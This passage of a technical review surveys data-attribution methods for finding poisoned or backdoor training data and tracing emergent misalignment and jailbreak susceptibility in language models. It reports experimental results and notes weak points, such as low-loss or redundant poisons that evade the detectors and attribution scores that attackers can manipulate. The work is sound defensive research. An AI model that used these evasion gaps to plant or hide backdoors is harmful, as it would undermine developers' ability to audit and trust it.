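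### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed a widely used version of this method. For a given target, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, such as half of it.
2. Train a new model on the subset and record its margin on the target, which is the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other label.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
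4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from the list of examples in the subset.

The fitted formula is called a datamodel:

predicted margin = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the subset includes example *i* and 0 if it doesn't, so the weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much including that example changes the margin. The same trained models can be used for every target, because only the recorded margins differ.

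Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. With heavily optimized code, each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight would need about a week for all of them. On new random subsets, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures was enough to make the network misclassify the test picture.

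Redundancy can reduce these weights, even though a low loss doesn't. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, put 50 poisons into CIFAR-10 and trained networks on random subsets of different sizes. Removing up to half the data didn't weaken the attack. A random half still contained about 25 poisons, which was enough to teach the trigger, so adding one more made no difference. A datamodel based on random halves would therefore give each poison a weight near zero. Easily learned poisons are especially likely to be redundant because the model needs fewer of them to learn the trigger.

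Lin and colleagues deal with this by varying the size of the subsets, so that some contain too few poisons for the attack to work. They estimate each example's average effect across the sizes. In a test with the 50 poisons, they trained about 12,500 networks and looked for the causes of particular misclassifications. On average, 96.9% of the pictures they flagged were poisons, but they found only 54.4% of the poisons. When they trained about 18,700 networks, each starting from the finished model instead of from scratch, they found 87.1%. The method needs an input on which the attack has already worked.

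### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels to search for poisons without a known target. They first ask what any such search must assume. In classical statistics, a defender knows roughly how clean data is distributed and looks for points that don't fit, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

The hats they pasted onto ImageNet cats show why this matters, since those poisoned images were plausible pictures with correct labels. Another of their examples involves no poisoning. ImageNet has a tennis ball class, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball". An attacker could exploit this exactly like a planted backdoor.

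Other researchers have found more such cases. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports that objects already appearing alongside others in a public image collection can serve as effective triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a trigger that made a normally trained network classify every tested cat as a bird.

These examples don't prove that detection without assumptions is impossible in general, but Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this claim in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They show that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take very few different values. A detector can still work against particular kinds of attack.

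Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by what they assume:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisons and clean examples are separate in the model's internal features | The attacker designs poisons that blend in there |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the picture | The attacker uses something larger but natural, such as a hat |
| Poisons don't improve accuracy on clean examples | The poisons have correct labels and do improve it |
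| The model can do well using only features shared by more examples than the attacker can poison | Accuracy also depends on rare features |

Defenses that use loss curves similarly assume that poisons are harder or easier to learn than clean data, or are learned in a less typical way.

### The strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as containing a red square. Its support is the set of training examples that have it. The function *g*(*k*) is the average margin on an example with the feature, for models that trained on exactly *k* other examples with the feature but not on that one. The strength of the feature at *k* is

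*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

which is the effect of adding one more supporting example. In this invented case, the feature is a red square and the listed label is "dog", so a positive margin means that the model answers "dog".

| Poisons in the training subset, *k* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin, *g*(*k*) | −4 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Strength, *s*(*k*) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

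If the whole dataset has four poisons, a random half contains about two, and the strength is 3. If the dataset has ten, a random half contains about five, and the strength is 0 even though the backdoor works perfectly. Subsets with 30% of that dataset would contain about three poisons, and the strength would be 1.

Khaddaj and colleagues added a small red square to 500 pictures, 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, and labeled them all as a single class. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. For each picture, they grouped the networks that hadn't trained on it by the number of poisons in their training data, then averaged the margins in each group. The margin on poisoned pictures rose steadily with the number of poisons, while the margin on clean pictures stayed the same. However, a random half of the data nearly always contains between 220 and 280 of the 500 poisons, so the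 experiment covered only a narrow range of poison counts.

### The detection algorithm

Khaddaj and colleagues fit a datamodel for every training example, treating each one as a target. Poisons with the same trigger raise one another's margins, so the algorithm looks for a group of examples with unusually large weights in each other's datamodels. For any proposed group, the strength of the shared feature is approximately the average, over the datamodels of its members, of

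average weight of the group's members − average weight of all other examples

If there are *p* poisons, the search is for the group of *p* examples with the highest value. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group consists of exactly the poisons under one condition. The trigger must be stronger than every other feature with the same number of supporting examples, by a gap δ that satisfies

δ > 2*pC* × √ε × *n*^(1/4)

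Here *n* is the number of training examples, ε is a bound on the datamodels' mean squared error, and *C* is a constant with no stated value. A defender therefore can't simply check the condition. The defender also doesn't know *p*, and finding the best group is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. The practical version uses a search that the proof doesn't cover:

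1. Choose a group size from a list of ten, ranging from 10 to 5,120.
2. Start with a random group and repeatedly make the swap between a member and an outsider that raises the value most. Stop when no swap helps.
3. Repeat this from 1,000 random starting groups for each size.
4. Score each example by how many of the final groups contain it, giving more weight to small groups.
5. Remove the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrain.

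Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, including four dirty-label attacks with two triggers, called A and B in the table. In the clean-label attacks marked "altered", they first made the pictures harder to recognize, as Turner and colleagues did. The last column gives the results of Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), an older defense that assumes poisons don't improve accuracy on clean examples.

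| Attack | Poisons | ROC-AUC of scores | Success rate before | After | After ISPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, trigger A | 1.5% | 0.943 | 87.94% | 0.81% | 0.70% |
| Dirty-label, trigger A | 5% | 0.923 | 96.38% | 1.44% | 0.67% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 1.5% | 0.744 | 50.49% | 1.18% | 0.58% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 5% | 0.802 | 99.21% | 2.30% | 0.75% |
| Clean-label, altered | 1.5% | 0.934 | 15.66% | 0.92% | 0.71% |
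| Clean-label, altered | 5% | 0.932 | 58.57% | 0.77% | 0.66% |
| Clean-label, unaltered | 5% | 0.911 | 26.09% | 3.56% | 9.90% |
| Clean-label, unaltered | 10% | 0.955 | 50.62% | 3.42% | 26.07% |

The algorithm stopped all eight attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better on six of them and kept more accuracy on all eight. It did worse on the unaltered clean-label attacks, probably because ordinary dog images with a trigger do help a model recognize clean dog images.

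The results on the altered clean-label poisons come closest to testing poisons with low loss, because these poisons often had a lower loss than clean pictures in Turner and colleagues' experiments. But Khaddaj and colleagues didn't report losses, and they trained their networks from scratch, so the results don't cover poisons that a model already fits before training on them.

### Is the backdoor really the strongest feature?

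Khaddaj and colleagues checked the assumption by using their knowledge of which pictures were poisons to compute the trigger's estimated strength on every training picture. In seven of the eight experiments, these estimates separated poisons from clean pictures with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97. The ROC-AUC was 0.999 even for the attack that succeeded only 15.66% of the time.

The exception was trigger A with 5% poisons, where the ROC-AUC was 0.609. Each random half contained about 1,250 poisons, and the margin had stopped rising well before that number. With subsets of 30%, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.993, and the table uses those smaller subsets for this attack. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by looking at the poisons' margins. A real defender, who wouldn't know which examples were poisons, would have to try several subset sizes, which would take many more training runs.

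Subsets can also be too small to contain enough poisons for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. A random 40% of their data would contain about 100 of the 250, and adding one more poisoned document might make little difference. Datamodels use only the finished networks, so slow learning of a trigger isn't a problem in itself, but a slowly learned trigger may need many poisons to have any effect.

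Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if an ordinary feature is stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defense would have no reason to flag the planted one instead. This argument is convincing for a feature like tennis balls, which anyone can add to a picture, but not in general. A trigger's effectiveness depends on the total rise in the margin from no poisons to all of them, while strength measures the effect of one more example at a particular point. The attack with trigger A and 5% poisons succeeded 96% of the time, yet the trigger's strength in random halves was close to zero. Many harmless features could have been stronger there without being better triggers.

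Many strong features can't serve as triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of rare dog breeds, where each added picture quickly improves accuracy on the breed. An attacker can't add a breed to a picture of a horse without turning it into a picture of a dog. Deleting pictures of the breed would make the model worse at recognizing it, so a defender has good reason to keep them and remove the poisons.

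The assumption also refers to a single strongest feature, but a dataset may contain several backdoors. A search from many random starting groups might find more than one of them, but Khaddaj and colleagues tested only one attack at a time. Alex and colleagues combined several attacks on CIFAR-10. Spectral Signatures, which Khaddaj and colleagues had used for comparison, performed best among the older defenses, but three of the attacks still succeeded almost every time. Finding the poisons from several backdoors is easier when the search starts from a known target. When Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors with 20 poisons each, they found between 65.5% and 89.5% of the poisons behind a given misclassification, with a precision above 96%.

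### TRAK and MAGIC

Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks in about a day on 16 graphics processors, because each network took only about 40 seconds to train. For a model that takes a day to train, 100,000 runs, one after another, would take more than 270 years.

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) replace most of the retraining with calculation. They train a small number of models on random subsets and treat each model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. They compress the gradients by random projection, which roughly preserves their dot products, and estimate the effect of each example with a standard formula for linear classifiers. To measure accuracy, they train models on new random subsets and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. By this measure, TRAK could match datamodels on CIFAR-10 and a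 language task with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes the two methods as comparable in quality.

However, the formula multiplies each training example's score by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the example's training label, and this brings back the low-loss penalty. TRAK averages this factor over models trained on different subsets, many of which don't include the example. This helps with a lone mislabeled picture, because models that weren't trained on it give its label a low probability. But models that weren't trained on a particular poison with a red square have still learned from other poisons to answer "dog", so averaging doesn't help in that case.

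Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that TRAK can get the exact ranking of examples wrong but still separates highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. Their main results apply to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks. They also define influence as the effect of removing one example, which is close to zero for a redundant poison.

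TRAK did badly in a direct test on poisons. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 examples, 500 of them poisons. TRAK's ROC-AUC for finding the poisons was at most 0.52, compared with 0.97 for the best version of TracIn. A method that used only the final model's gradients also reached just 0.52. These results are consistent with the low-loss penalty, since TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, but the study didn't compare poisons by their loss.

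Predicting the effect of random removals is evidently a different task from finding poisons. GAS, Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalized score, did much worse than TRAK on Park and colleagues' measure, but it found the poisons almost perfectly in several of Hammoudeh and Lowd's attacks.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) is more accurate than TRAK for small changes to the data. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, then works backward through every training step to compute exactly how a slight change in each example's weight would change the final output. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell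 as they removed more data, up to 20%.

For one target, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on CIFAR-10. TRAK takes 20 to 100 times longer than MAGIC for a single target, but its running time barely grows with more targets, while MAGIC has to repeat its calculation for each one. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so developers may have to adjust theirs.

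Because MAGIC accounts for the whole training run, it can capture a poison's indirect effect through later clean examples, which TracIn can miss. But each step's contribution to the MAGIC score is still proportional to the example's gradient at that step, so a poison that the model fits from the start would score close to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom evaluated MAGIC on random removals, which might remove a few poisons but would leave most in place. MAGIC has not yet been tested on finding a large group of redundant, low-loss poisons.

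## Tracing harmful behavior to fine-tuning data in language models

Datamodels and MAGIC are impractical for a developer who fine-tunes a language model on a million examples and wants to know which of them make it comply with harmful requests. The methods that work at this scale mostly compare compressed gradients. They have found some data that weakens safety training, but most of them need good examples of the target harm. Hardly any experiments have tested them on poisons that the model already fits.

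### Making gradients small enough to store

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single example's gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a million gradients would take up 14 petabytes. Influence functions also need the inverse Hessian. Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation of the Hessian that treats each layer separately. The computation is still slow. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report in *IF-GUIDE* that, with the same approximation, scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

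Random projection, which TRAK also uses, compresses gradients into far fewer numbers. In a language model, a program can apply it without forming the full gradient. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. For each token, the gradient for that matrix is the outer product of two lists of numbers, the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output. If both lists have 4,096 entries, the matrix's gradient has 16.8 million. Randomly projecting each list down to 32 entries before multiplying them reduces that to 1,024.

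Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress this further by approximating the small table as one column multiplied by one row, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. Comparing two examples doesn't require rebuilding their tables. If one example has column *u* and row *v*, and the other has *u*′ and *v*′, their similarity in that layer is

(*u* · *u*′) × (*v* · *v*′)

Suppose *u* is (1, 2), *v* is (3, 1), *u*′ is (2, 0) and *v*′ is (1, 1). The dot product of *u* and *u*′ is 2, and that of *v* and *v*′ is 4, so the similarity is 2 × 4 = 8. Multiplying the two full tables entry by entry and adding the results gives the same number. LoRIF needed up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method that kept the whole projected table, and it ran on models with up to 70 billion parameters and datasets of up to 3.8 million examples.

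Using gradients from only the last few layers saves computing time, because a program calculates gradients backward from the output and can stop early. The full backward pass normally takes about twice as long as the forward pass that produces the model's answer, so stopping early avoids most of the computation. But a poison may mainly affect earlier layers, which these gradients leave out.

### SimpleLoRIF

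In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues combine these techniques in a method called SimpleLoRIF. To filter a dataset for general safety, it works as follows:

1. Collect examples of the harm. Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe responses from a public dataset called SafeRLHF.
2. Compute gradients for all the harmful responses and all the training examples, using a small model with 0.6 billion parameters and only its last four blocks of layers.
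3. Project each layer's gradient to 32 by 32 numbers and store it as one column and one row.
4. Group the harmful responses into clusters with similar gradients, and score each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster.
5. Remove the 20% of training examples with the highest scores, and fine-tune on the rest.

Scoring the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight H100s. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well gradients predicted which math problems a model would newly solve after training. Two blocks gave a ROC-AUC of 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for harmful behavior.

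SimpleLoRIF also leaves out LoRIF's Hessian correction. Reddy and colleagues argue that a filter only needs to rank examples, not to predict the exact effect of removing one. But the correction can change the ranking too, so leaving it out may reduce accuracy.

The basic similarity score is a dot product, so it penalizes low-loss examples. For the clustered scores, Reddy and colleagues describe a version that divides by the gradients' lengths, which would remove this penalty, as it does in GAS. They didn't compare the losses of removed and kept examples, so it's unclear how the filter treats data that the model already fits.

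### Insecure code and the need for a target

Reddy and colleagues first tested whether gradients connect insecure code to emergent misalignment. They took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code and asked them questions unrelated to programming. They had another language model pick out the clearly misaligned answers, then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average similarity to those answers.

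The ROC-AUC was 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen, meaning that a random insecure example outscored a random secure one about 60% of the time with Qwen. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a filter cutoff that wrongly removes 1% of the secure examples would catch about 2.5% of the insecure ones with Qwen and 22% with Mistral. The Qwen result is evidence of a connection, but a filter based on it would miss almost all the harmful data at that cutoff.

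The connection also depended on the model already being misaligned. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the ROC-AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so a developer who screened the code with either original model would have learned almost nothing.

Using another model's misaligned answers as targets gave mixed results. When the fine-tuned Mistral model computed the gradients for Qwen's answers, the ROC-AUC was 0.832, nearly as high as with Mistral's own answers. When the fine-tuned Qwen model computed the gradients for Mistral's answers, the ROC-AUC was 0.247, which means a secure code example outranked an insecure one in about three of every four pairs. A developer who removed the highest-scoring examples from that second ranking would have deleted mostly secure code.

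An investigator whose model has already misbehaved can use the model's answers as the target that attribution needs, but a developer screening data in advance has to guess what the harm will look like and find examples of it. Backdoors are particularly difficult because the developer doesn't know the trigger, and even FIT searches only the inputs that the developer supplies.

### Filtering Tulu 3

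In a more practical test, Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3 to make a dataset called SafeTulu. They fine-tuned several models on it and attacked them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. They compared SafeTulu with datasets made by removing 20% of the data in three other ways: at random, by a language model's safety judgments, and by He and colleagues' gradient ranking. The table gives the attack success rates.

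| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | Language model judge | He and colleagues' ranking | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22% on the three small models. This figure is relative, since the rate for Qwen fell by 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu also did best against an attack that leads the model toward a harmful answer over several turns of conversation, lowering success rates by 3 to 7 points. Scores on tests of general knowledge, math and coding mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

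The gradients came from a small Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned on Tulu 3, yet the filter also helped Llama and Olmo. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between fine-tuning data and ordinary unsafe responses is more direct than the link between insecure code and broad misalignment, and so transfers more easily between models.

Removing more data did not keep helping. For the smaller Llama model, GCG succeeded 30.3% of the time after the filter removed 20% of the data, but 39.0% after it removed 40%, slightly more than with no filter. Some of the removed examples probably supported safety. At the 20% setting, the filter removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets with many refusals of harmful requests. A refusal may resemble an unsafe response in gradient space because both respond to the same kind of request.

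The filter also removed more examples with Python error messages and more simple coding tasks than expected by chance. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying, but they stress that they haven't shown this. They also didn't plant any poisons in Tulu 3, so the experiment measures the overall effect of removing about 188,000 examples, not how many of them were harmful.

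### Other methods that use examples of the harm

SimpleLoRIF is one of several methods that score fine-tuning data. They differ in what the defender has to supply.

| Method | What the defender supplies | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleLoRIF | Harmful responses | Training examples with similar gradients |
| IF-Guide | Toxic and harmless text | Tokens that make toxic text likelier |
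| DataShield | Compliant and refusing replies to requests | Examples that push the model toward complying |
| Influence filter for summaries | Clean documents and tests for expected kinds of harm | Influential examples that fail a test |
| GradSentry | Only the model and the dataset | Gradients spread over many directions |

Coalson and colleagues developed IF-Guide to stop models from learning to write toxic text, such as insults and threats. They first tried ordinary influence functions by training a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, removing the documents that seemed to contribute most to toxic completions, and retraining. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

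IF-Guide changes the scoring in two ways. It subtracts each example's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, so that punctuation and common words no longer raise the score. It also scores every token separately, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence. The program selects up to 2% of all tokens, favoring documents with many high scores. It keeps these tokens in the data but trains the model to make them less likely:

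loss = −(sum of ln *p* over ordinary tokens) + (sum of ln *p* over selected tokens)

To measure toxicity, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 completions for each prompt and recorded the highest score from a toxicity classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with a billion parameters, IF-Guide lowered the average of these scores from 0.585 to 0.118. Removing documents that the same classifier flagged as toxic lowered it only to 0.375. Across four models, IF-Guide reduced the average by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. It also made text prediction somewhat worse, raising the billion-parameter model's perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. A model with 160 million parameters could select the tokens for larger models. Together with other savings, this cut the scoring time from 145 hours to 7.5.

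IF-Guide also penalizes the selected tokens instead of just removing them, so these gains don't come from better attribution alone. Scoring each token separately should help when a few surprising tokens cause most of an answer's harm but the answer's average loss is low. But each token's score still depends on the size of its gradient, so IF-Guide will probably miss tokens that the model already predicts well.

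According to Reddy and colleagues, *DataShield* compares the model's internal activity on compliant and refusing replies to find a direction that represents compliance. It then chooses the layer that matters most for safety and ranks training examples by how far they shift along that direction. This score doesn't use the gradient of the training loss, so it doesn't automatically shrink for examples the model already fits. It is still limited to the kind of harm that the compliance direction captures.

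A different method with the same name, *DataShield*, is designed for data that several models will share. It builds safe and unsafe directions from several safety-trained models instead of one. It can remove risky examples entirely, or exclude only the risky passage from training and keep the rest. It lowered attack success rates on various models while largely preserving their usefulness. Combining several models might reduce the transfer failures that Reddy and colleagues saw with insecure code, although this DataShield was tested on compliance with harmful requests rather than insecure code.

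### Looking for unusual influence

The influence filter in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, by Thota and Nilizadeh, doesn't require an example of a misbehaving model. It selects the 20% of training examples with the most influence on clean documents, then tests whether each example's summary reverses the document's sentiment, contains toxic language, contradicts the facts or describes demographic groups unequally. If the summary has any of these problems, the filter flags the example as a poison. The method then uses gradient ascent to make the model unlearn the flagged examples.

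In experiments where 10% of the data was poisoned, the suspects included 71% to 88% of the poisons, depending on the model and attack. For one model and the sentiment attack, they included 86%. Since the suspects made up 20% of the data, about 43% of them were poisons. The later tests raised precision to 95%. Thota and Nilizadeh report a recall of 93% for the same case, which can't be the share of all poisons that the method found, because only 86% reached the tests. If it is the share of those 86% that the tests caught, the method found about 80% of all poisons.

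Much of the detection therefore depends on the tests, which check for the same four kinds of harm that the attacks caused. The attacks also made the poisons easier for the influence step to find. The model should assign a low probability to a summary that reverses the sentiment of its document, which gives that summary a large gradient. When the attacker spread the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Thota and Nilizadeh did not test poisons that all had low influence.

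### GradSentry and poisons that fit

*GradSentry*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, needs neither a target nor a list of harms. It scores each example by the shape of its gradient. Any table of numbers is a sum of simple tables, each made of one column multiplied by one row, and the singular values measure how strong each of these parts is. GradSentry works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the model's output layer, and keep an eighth of its rows and columns.
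2. Find the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum, which gives shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆.
3. Compute the normalized entropy, −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ ln *p*₁₆) / ln 16.
4. Plot the distribution of these scores over the dataset, place the cutoff in the valley between its two peaks, and remove everything above it. If there is no clear valley, use 0.7.

The score is 0 if the gradient has a single direction, 0.5 if it has four equally strong ones, and 1 if it has sixteen.

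Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested GradSentry on four question-answering datasets with four backdoor attacks, with poisons making up 10% of the data. It found every poison in all 16 cases, and no attack worked after retraining. It flagged few clean examples on three of the datasets, but on WebQA only 54% to 58% of the flagged examples were poisons. It also found every poison when the share of poisons ranged from 1% to 90%, where methods based on clustering often failed.

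GradSentry doesn't penalize low-loss examples in the usual sense. Multiplying a whole gradient by 0.01 leaves the shares unchanged, so a small gradient can still get a high score. But GradSentry assumes that clean examples fit what the model already knows and poisons don't, and the experiments test this only on poisons whose responses don't fit. In all four attacks, the poisoned response was a normal answer plus the same text telling the user to click a malicious link.

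That added text could explain much of the result. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token, and a token's term shrinks as the model assigns that token a higher probability. If the loss covers only the answer, the gradient for a two-token answer has at most two directions, and its score is at most 0.25. An unexpected sentence with a link adds many low-probability tokens and so more directions. GradSentry may therefore be detecting long, unexpected additions to short answers, whether or not they belong to a backdoor.

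GradSentry may miss poisons that fit what the model already knows. The lists and arithmetic answers that weakened refusals in He and colleagues' experiments have no trigger or odd ending, so their gradients may resemble those of ordinary answers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the method and diluted the poisons with ordinary sentences and parts of correct answers. GradSentry still found all the poisons, but they still contained the malicious link. The researchers limit their claim of robustness to this attack and leave poisons designed to have low entropy to future work.

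### Do influence estimates work on language models?

The strongest evidence against influence functions comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to identify the training example that most influenced a harmful answer. In a separate test, they planted backdoors with one, three or five triggers and counted a training example as correct if it had the same trigger as the target. They compared three gradient-based estimates of influence with RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of the training example and the target. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked example was correct.

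| Training data | Best influence estimate, Llama | RepSim, Llama | Best influence estimate, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% harmful | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| 25% harmful | 52.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 98.3% |
| 8% harmful | 7.3% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |
| One trigger | 73.0% | 100% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Five triggers | 42.6% | 100% | 20.0% | 95.7% |

The influence estimates failed when the harmful data was rare or came from several attacks, which is when a defender needs them. RepSim did far better, but when 8% of the data was harmful, its top ranks still contained only 51.3% of the harmful examples for Llama and 16.1% for Mistral. RepSim also depends on the harmful examples resembling the target, and insecure code may not resemble hostile conversation.

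Li and colleagues give three explanations for the failure. One is that the Hessian has few large eigenvalues, so the constant added to stabilize its inverse dominates the result. Estimates with the Hessian then become almost the same as estimates without it, as they did in the experiments. Another is that nobody can say exactly when fine-tuning has converged, and the rankings changed unpredictably during training.

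Their third explanation is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama's parameters about the same distance from the original model, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two changes of the same length can point in different directions, and influence estimates use the direction.

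Li and colleagues did not test renormalized estimates, so the low-loss penalty may have contributed to the failure. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) and Wang and Deng's *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) show that people can also manipulate attribution scores on purpose. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), researchers rarely consider this possibility.

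Newer comparisons suggest that the choice of estimate matters a great deal. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared how well several methods found 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be less than 0.01 for a random ranking. DataInf, one of the estimates that had failed in the earlier study, scored 0.152. LESS, which compares the directions of gradients but not their lengths, scored 0.659. RepSim scored lower than LESS, at 0.404, so its advantage in the earlier experiments doesn't hold everywhere.

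Kachler and colleagues also propose a faster method, Influcoder, which trains a small text model to reproduce gradient-based rankings and then scores new examples from their text alone. It scored 0.646 in the same test and took about two minutes, plus four minutes of preparation, compared with 80 minutes for LESS. Its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of data it wasn't trained on, which is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose poisons unlike anything the defender has prepared for.

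These results contradict the claim that gradients carry no useful information about language models, but a particular estimate may still fail without warning. Before relying on a method, a defender could plant a few known poisons in a copy of the dataset and check whether the method finds them, though it could still miss other kinds.

### Tracing emergent misalignment to pretraining

Fine-tuning may cause emergent misalignment by strengthening something the model learned earlier, which raises the question of which pretraining documents taught it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied this without influence estimates. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many features, such as one that responds to sarcasm. Their study had four stages:

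1. Fine-tune four models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security, and fine-tune other copies on good advice.
2. Find the features that are more active in the misaligned copies.
3. Strengthen those features one at a time in the well-behaved copies, to see which ones cause misalignment.
4. Rank a million web documents by how strongly each of these features responds to them.

Strengthening one feature in a 27-billion-parameter model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Many of the documents that activated such features described villains, domination or manipulation. Others had no harmful subject but shared a mocking or cynical tone, so a filter for harmful topics would miss them.

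Vetter and colleagues then tested whether the documents could cause misalignment themselves. They selected documents for three of the features, added a matching question to each, and had another model clean up the text while keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning instead on new questions and answers that another model wrote based on the same documents raised the misaligned share to as much as 10.4%, with fewer than 10% incoherent. In the same model, questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0%, which suggests that the subject of the documents mattered as well as their form.

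This is a looser form of attribution than estimating influence, because a document can strongly activate a feature without having helped to create it. The million documents are also a stand-in for the real training data, since nobody outside the companies knows what these models trained on. Testing this directly would require adding or removing such documents before pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

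Text written by a language model is probably easier for another model to predict than text from blogs and fan sites. If so, a filter that removes high-loss examples would be less likely to remove the model-written data, which caused more misalignment. Vetter and colleagues did not report the losses, but measuring them on both datasets would test this and take little compute.
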